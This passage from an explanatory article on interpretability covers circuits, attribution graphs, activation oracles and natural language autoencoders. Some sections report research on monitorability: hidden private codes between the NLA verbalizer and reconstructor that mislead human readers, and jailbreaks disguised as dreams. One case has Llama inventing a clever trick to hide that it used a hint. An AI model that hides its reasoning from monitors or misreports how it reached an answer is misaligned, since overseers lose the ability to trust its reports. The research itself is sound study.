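| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when someone removes the name movers |

In words, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

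Each label needed its own evidence. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

They also wanted to know what the S-inhibition heads pass on, since it could be the name to avoid or the position to avoid. They patched in outputs from sentences in which one or both of these were wrong, and found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

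logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to Mary. T is 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it names Mary. The formula gives position more than twice as much weight as the name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

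Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because these other heads had started doing the same job. Removing a part and seeing no change therefore doesn't prove that the part was unused. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model.

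### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's. To calculate F(C), they knocked out every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over the contrasting sentences. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as a name belonging in a certain place, but removes the information about which name it is.

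A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) is the model's score and F(C) is the circuit's. The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of that score, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

This sounds good, but faithfulness is a weak test. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. If a model contains two redundant mechanisms, a circuit with just one of them can pass. A complete circuit should therefore keep behaving like the model when the same parts are missing from both. For every set K of the circuit's parts, this gap should be small:

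|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

There are too many sets to try them all. When the researchers tested random sets and whole classes of heads, the gap was small for the full circuit and much larger for the simpler one. But when they built K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could explain them.

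Minimality rules out unnecessary parts. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing v changes the score once K has been removed. Every part passed, though for some the change was only about 1 percent of the original score.

The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first layer had little effect on performance, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues explained a large part of the computation and acknowledged that the rest was unexplained.

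If the model finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives away the milk raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong answer, "John," above "Mary" from 0.7 percent to 23.4 percent. Inserting an extra "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

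### Attribution graphs

Attention heads, MLPs and most single neurons each take part in many unrelated tasks. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that uses finer parts and traces the model's computation on one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

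They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses features to reproduce what the MLPs compute. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a "replacement model", a rough copy of the original whose parts are easier for people to label. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easily predicted tokens.

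To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding "error nodes", which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output, and by holding the attention weights at their values from the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may still compute that output differently.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The strength of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 3, the edge contributes 6 to the total input of "say Austin". A full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, which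 removes about 90 percent of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behavior. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". A stored association between Dallas and Austin would produce the same answer as working out the state first, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one Haiku used. In the graph, "Dallas" features raised "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features raised "say Austin". The graph also had a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use both routes.

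Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. After settling the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### Planning a rhyme

The method's best-known result concerns poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before the second line began. Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme word.

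When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that token, Haiku tended to write a line that led naturally to "habit". When they switched on a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green". The same changes at other tokens did not affect the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers call this planning because a word the model has not yet written influences the words before it.

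When the researchers injected a word at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. This shows that Haiku can use a word placed at the newline, but not that it usually puts one there itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other half, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

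Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They used a simpler technique to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one token. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

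Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of each couplet, then had the models fill in the last word again. All of the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the second line must have been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models as small as a billion parameters.

Other work on open models gives less support for planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that interventions at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines, although the same interventions changed the rhyme when applied where the model produces the rhyming word. Ordinary patching, which needs no transcoder, also had no effect at the newline. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the larger open models began the second line with little planning, and their rhyming features became important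 only near its end. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, to predict the rhyme. Activations at the newline predicted it better than those at the first word of the next line, and in the Gemma 3 models this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. These results show that the activations contain information about the rhyme, but they don't establish that the model uses it.

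The disagreement may be partly due to where researchers intervened. The steering that worked consistently for Maar and colleagues was on the last word of the first line. A model that has no plan at the newline, and uses that word only when choosing a rhyme, would also respond to this steering. Size may also matter, since *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that its models are a hundredth to a thousandth of Haiku's size. The interventions on Haiku are good evidence that it planned the lines tested, but they don't establish that language models in general write poetry this way.

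### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Some of the failures have known causes. Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that follows the letter B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added explanations of attention to the graphs. In another case, the model refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling. The researchers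 couldn't trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The replacement model can also get the right output through a different computation from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but after more layers they diverged considerably.

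Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method for safety audits. Auditors might get lucky and catch a problem, but there is a "very significant likelihood" that they will miss the computation that matters. Finding nothing with these tools should be only slightly reassuring.

### Smaller circuits and automatic labels

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and they introduce errors of their own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too early. The paper traces how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and was as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Much of the improvement came from measuring individual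 neurons inside the MLP, because measuring the MLP's combined output had made circuits about 100 times larger.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment and found 257 important neurons. They hand-picked 23 of these for their especially meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes such a match more likely, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the match. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

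*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, automates the labeling. For each neuron, the system calculates a profile of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes a label for each group, and another tries to predict the group's profile from the label, much as a proposer and a verifier work on collections of text.

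They applied this to a prompt in which a user complains of "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry and has five pills left. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gives dangerous medical advice in response, such as taking all five. In their test, 28 percent of the responses were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88 percent, though about a fifth of the responses became incoherent. Switching off a group that responds to "ridiculous" lowered it to 12 percent, and doubling that group's activity raised it to 90 percent. Earlier researchers had reworded the prompt 150 ways and found that the harmful share could vary from 0 to 88.5 percent. The new work identified neurons behind that sensitivity, which a developer can adjust.

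Language models can also do the grouping for attribution graphs, which takes a person one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do it for about five cents per small graph. It found a group for the middle step (such as Texas) in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

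A more radical approach is to train models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to zero, so that each part connects to few others. For simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and removing a circuit severely impaired performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. But a circuit in a specially trained model doesn't explain the models already in use. Gao and colleagues are trying to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other.

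### Several explanations for one behavior

Even a small circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they computed Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs. Different circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched how a network responded to interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

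Some of this variety may be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that discovery methods can return circuits with different parts that carry out the same computation, much as the Clock and the Pizza may be two versions of one algorithm. Other variety is real, because a model with backup heads contains more than one route to the answer, but this doesn't undermine the idea of a mechanism. When two explanations predict different outputs for a new input or intervention, researchers can test which is right.

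These replies don't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who found different algorithms, not just different parts, that fit the same network. A circuit that passes the usual tests is a good account of how a model could be producing its behavior, but there may be other good accounts. This matters most when someone wants to show that a model lacks a mechanism, because finding one benign mechanism behind an answer doesn't rule out a second, less benign one.

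### From one prompt to the next

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and Wang and colleagues used only 15 templates. The algorithm they described fails on their own harder examples. If both names occur twice, ruling out repeated names leaves nothing to output, yet GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name about 77 percent of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts that break the algorithm's assumptions and concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had thought. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a circuit, but the explanation in words was evidently too narrow.

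How well a circuit carries over to other examples of a task also depends on the size of its parts. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples, but they consist largely of the same MLPs for every task, so they reveal little about any particular task. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. The active features can also vary between similar examples. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

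Still, some parts do the same job in very different contexts. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out the last digit. The second set includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. (When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the one.) Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature helps to predict the final 5. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. Few people would have guessed from Haiku's outputs that it uses the same feature for sums and citations.

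### The labels are descriptions too

A circuit diagram without labels is only a list of numbered parts and connections. Ameisen and colleagues' method has four steps: splitting the model into parts, describing the parts, tracing how they interact and validating the result. They label a feature mainly by reading texts that activate it. A label like "Texas" therefore describes how the texts that activate the feature differ from those that don't. This makes it close to a distribution-level description, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

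Ameisen and colleagues misinterpreted a feature even in arithmetic. From the texts alone, they took the feature for 6 plus 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it. They could correct this by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete table exists for refusals, and they wonder how much worse their mistakes must be there.

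Arora and colleagues conclude in *ADAG* that even if researchers could take a model apart perfectly, they would still need language models to put the result into words. (Other researchers skip the taking apart and train models to turn activations directly into sentences.) For eight groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit, predictions based on a language model's labels had an average correlation of 0.81 with the groups' real effects on the output, compared with 0.65 for a human expert's labels. Even the language model's labels left about a third of the variation unexplained.

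A mechanistic account still relies on descriptions, but they are easier to test because each describes one part of the model, which a researcher can isolate and change. Switching off 13 neurons has the same effect whether or not "pills safety redirect" is a good name for them. In the best cases, the description is exact. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with formulas and lose no accuracy. Nobody can write such a formula for "harmful request", so an explanation of why a model refuses depends on how well that label describes what the feature responds to.

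## Putting a model's internal states into words

Researchers also use labels like these without tracing a circuit. Activation-reading tools turn activations into labels, scores or sentences. Some label one neuron or feature at a time, and others are language models trained to write about a whole activation. They all need white-box access, but their output describes the activations rather than explaining how the model computed them.

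### Labeling neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for what the passages had in common, such as "legal clauses". To score the label, they gave it to a second model along with some text, and that model predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so it is 1 for a perfect label and about 0 for a useless one.

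Most of the labels scored badly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. One reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can cover, so researchers now often label sparse autoencoder features instead. The models that write the labels have also improved. In a 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reported that open models with 8 billion parameters could describe neurons as well as people do, or slightly better.

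Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from OpenAI's researchers that even a high score doesn't show whether a label describes what a neuron responds to or something that merely occurs with it. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "plaintiff". The label "legal clauses" might score well on court documents and fail on a rental contract. The score also covers only what activates the neuron, so a label can score well without describing how the neuron affects the output.

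### Running a layer on its labels

If labels capture what a layer computes, a model should still work with guesses based on those labels in place of the layer's real activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder to imitate one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. Llama 3 8B then read each label and the text so far, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these ratings, substituted them for the real activations, and ran the rest of the model as usual.

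The rewritten model predicted text about as badly as it did with the layer's output deleted. Its loss matched that of an early version of Pythia trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data. The transcoder caused some of the damage, since using it with its real activations already raised the loss to that of a version trained on 25 percent of the data.

The main problem was false alarms. When a feature should have been off, Llama rated it as off about 80 percent of the time. With 32,768 features, the other 20 percent comes to roughly 6,500 features wrongly switched on for each token, compared with 32 that should be on. Even 99 percent accuracy would give more than 300 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings so that each feature was active about as often as it really is. This removed many false alarms but also switched off features that should have been on.

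Longer labels and a stronger model than Llama 3 8B might do better, and Paulo and Belrose suggest writing each label by contrasting a feature with very similar ones. Still, a label that is good enough for a person to recognize a feature can be far too vague to compute with.

### Asking questions about an activation

Labels describe one part of a model at a time. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a language model to answer questions about a model's activations. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a conversation and ran the target model on the combined text. GPT wrote questions and answers about the instruction. They then fine-tuned a copy of the target model, called the decoder, to give those answers using only the activations from the conversation part. The decoder never receives the instruction, so it has to infer it from those activations.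 Without this training, a copy of the model interprets activations poorly because they are unlike its usual input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization to new kinds of activations and questions as a limitation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, their oracles learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text (is this statement true?) and to predict the words just before or after the place an activation came from. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the program adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

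h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives v the same length as h, whichever layer v came from.

When a decoder answers questions about a model's activations, it is hard to tell whether the answers describe the model or only the text the model has read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested a LatentQA decoder on questions used in earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3's activations, the decoder got 64 percent right on average. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 given only the prompt and the question also got 64 percent. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good in most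 categories. So a decoder could do well by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the decoder knowledge that the target model lacked, the decoder often attributed that knowledge to the target.

Invented facts avoid this problem. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then collected activations from prompts that gave only a name. They asked the oracle for details such as the person's favorite food. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so it could do better than guessing only by reading the target's activations. It was right about 14 percent of the time for open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy, and 35 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Oracles can therefore read some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, but they missed most of it here. The fine-tuned models also had a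 weak grasp of these facts, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and seldom indicate when an answer is uncertain, because they weren't trained to do so. They also say that the method gives up mechanistic understanding for convenience. The oracle returns an answer, but a researcher can't see which part of the activation it came from.

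### A short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make the answers easier to check by forcing the information through a short list. An encoder compares an activation a with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest for each token:

a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ and b give the strength of each concept, TopK sets all but the 16 largest strengths to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a list of numbers the decoder can use. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives a′ and a question, but not the original a. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

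The encoder and decoder were first trained together on 48-token stretches of web text. Llama 3.1 8B read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed Llama's activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16 tokens. This step needs no human labels. The encoder was then frozen, and the decoder was fine-tuned on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status.

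In one test, researchers asked Llama for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, but it did best without the list, when it received the full activations. A LatentQA decoder came a close second. The list had mixed effects on the decoder's answers about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it normally refuses. When the prompt disguised a harmful request as a dream, the decoder with the list mentioned the harmful action in half of its answers, compared with less than 30 percent for every other method. With a more complicated disguise, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success. The list makes answers easier to trace but can leave out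 information the decoder needs.

Tracing an answer is also difficult. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues count as independent support for the decoder's answer. But the label begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may respond partly to periods, and requests that end in one might activate it regardless of topic.

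A second case has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 as greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what else the model was considering, about 30 percent of its answers mentioned times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in more than 90 percent of cases. Earlier researchers had suppressed date-related neurons and found that this corrected the mistake. Their intervention is much better evidence that dates cause the error than the agreement between the decoder and the labels is.

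### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor a list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), as described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two language models made from copies of the target. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs its best guess at the activation, AR(z). Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

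L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, the text must contain information about it. To report how well this works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The trained NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

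The loss doesn't reward readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and summarizes what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer then generates several descriptions of each activation and learns to favor those that the reconstructor turns into the closest match. It is penalized for drifting too far from its earlier style.

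An NLA's description can include something nobody thought to ask about, which is why Anthropic uses NLAs in audits. Working without a question also removes a source of error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points, and an oracle could build a false answer from a cue in the question. However, each NLA description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long transcript would require an impractical amount of compute.

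### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which the words don't mean what they appear to mean. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "French" and "German" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The FVE stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions gets the wrong language.

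Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But paraphrasing a false claim preserves it, so the test could miss a code like the one with French and German.

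Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on stories built from templates, where the truth of every claim is known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A reconstructor trained separately depended on it much less, while still using the true claims. This toy setting doesn't show that the NLAs for Claude have codes. Denamganaï tested two of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found signs of a private convention in one, but that convention did not explain why readers of the descriptions failed to tell true accounts from false ones.

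### False claims

A more common problem is confabulation, a fluent but false statement in plain English about a text or internal state. Given a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA may name a king or a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the claims in descriptions by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, and found that claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise focusing on themes and repeated claims.

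In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description got the theme right, a performer's real name, but gave three different names for him, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An unsupported claim isn't always false, because an activation may also contain the model's expectations about what comes next, but these names contradict both the source and each other.

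The same descriptions still let a model that read nothing else pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Using descriptions to tell similar accounts apart is much harder. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation and false versions that changed one or two details, then had a language model rank them. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking, the model scored 12 with descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 with those for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcripts, it scored 92 to 100.

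The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the gist, which would explain why reconstruction tolerates so many errors. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and could detect a worse reconstruction for only about 2 percent of them, though the test is insensitive and probably misses some cases.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved, though the descriptions also became more informative. Lek's team slowed the rise by rewarding descriptions for helping to remove noise from a scrambled activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially reduced false claims by adding a reward, near the end of training, for claims that a language model judged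 true. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

Bazzani and Mossing also have some of the best evidence that NLAs do more than repeat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. The descriptions wouldn't have helped if they had only repeated the text. But the verbalizer may have made some of these inferences itself, so it is hard to tell how much was already in the activation.

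### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation at that point. At a high enough strength, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and about half the time it ended in "mouse" or "house", as intended.

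So the edited words correspond to a direction that affects the rhyme. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognize, adding a direction for "mouse" could make that word more likely even if Opus had no plan. The experiment also tests only the edited words, because the contribution from the rest of the description largely cancels in the subtraction. The steering worked even though the description mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt.

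Their second experiment avoids the first problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus almost always gave an even number, although the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't add the word "odd" or any number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

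Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what Opus believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. The activation affects the choice on either reading, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning toward certain answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, so the weaker reading seems right. The behavior was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

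### What a correct reading leaves out

Suppose an NLA correctly describes an activation from the prompt about Dallas as representing "Texas". The description doesn't show which earlier steps produced "Texas", or whether the model used it to answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene on Haiku to establish that it used "Texas". Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without explaining what the activation does.

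Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt to find out whether the hint caused their answers. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In a similar test, Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor their improvements to the method made the descriptions much better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that, at least in the two models tested, the activations did contain this information and the descriptions left it out.

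Descriptions can still suggest where to look for a mechanism. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer, 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. To check, the researchers traced an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and influenced Opus's reply more strongly than the tool's output did.

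## Predicting how a model will act on new inputs

We can use that explanation of Opus's answer to predict its answers to other prompts. If Opus reported 491 because it had already solved the problem, then on a problem too hard for it to solve without a tool, it should report whatever number the rigged tool returns. Anyone who can send prompts to Opus can test this. If Opus doesn't report the tool's number on those harder problems, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

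We can test any explanation of a model's behavior by giving it to a person or another model, changing the input, and checking whether this reader predicts the new behavior correctly. Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong, Jacob Steinhardt and others proposed this test in 2023 under the name counterfactual simulatability. It lets us compare a sentence about outputs, a feature label and a circuit on the same scale. A fair test also needs predictions from a reader who doesn't have the explanation, because a transcript alone is often enough to predict the behavior.

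### Explaining behavior by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that produces such tests automatically. It works in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, 30 times each.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. For each behavior, it writes a yes-or-no question that a reader can settle from a single answer.
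3. **Prompt edits.** An Opus agent runs 10 to 15 counterfactual experiments, some of them meant to rule out rival explanations. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behavior occurs.
4. **Verification.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The system keeps explanations that score at least 8 out of 10.

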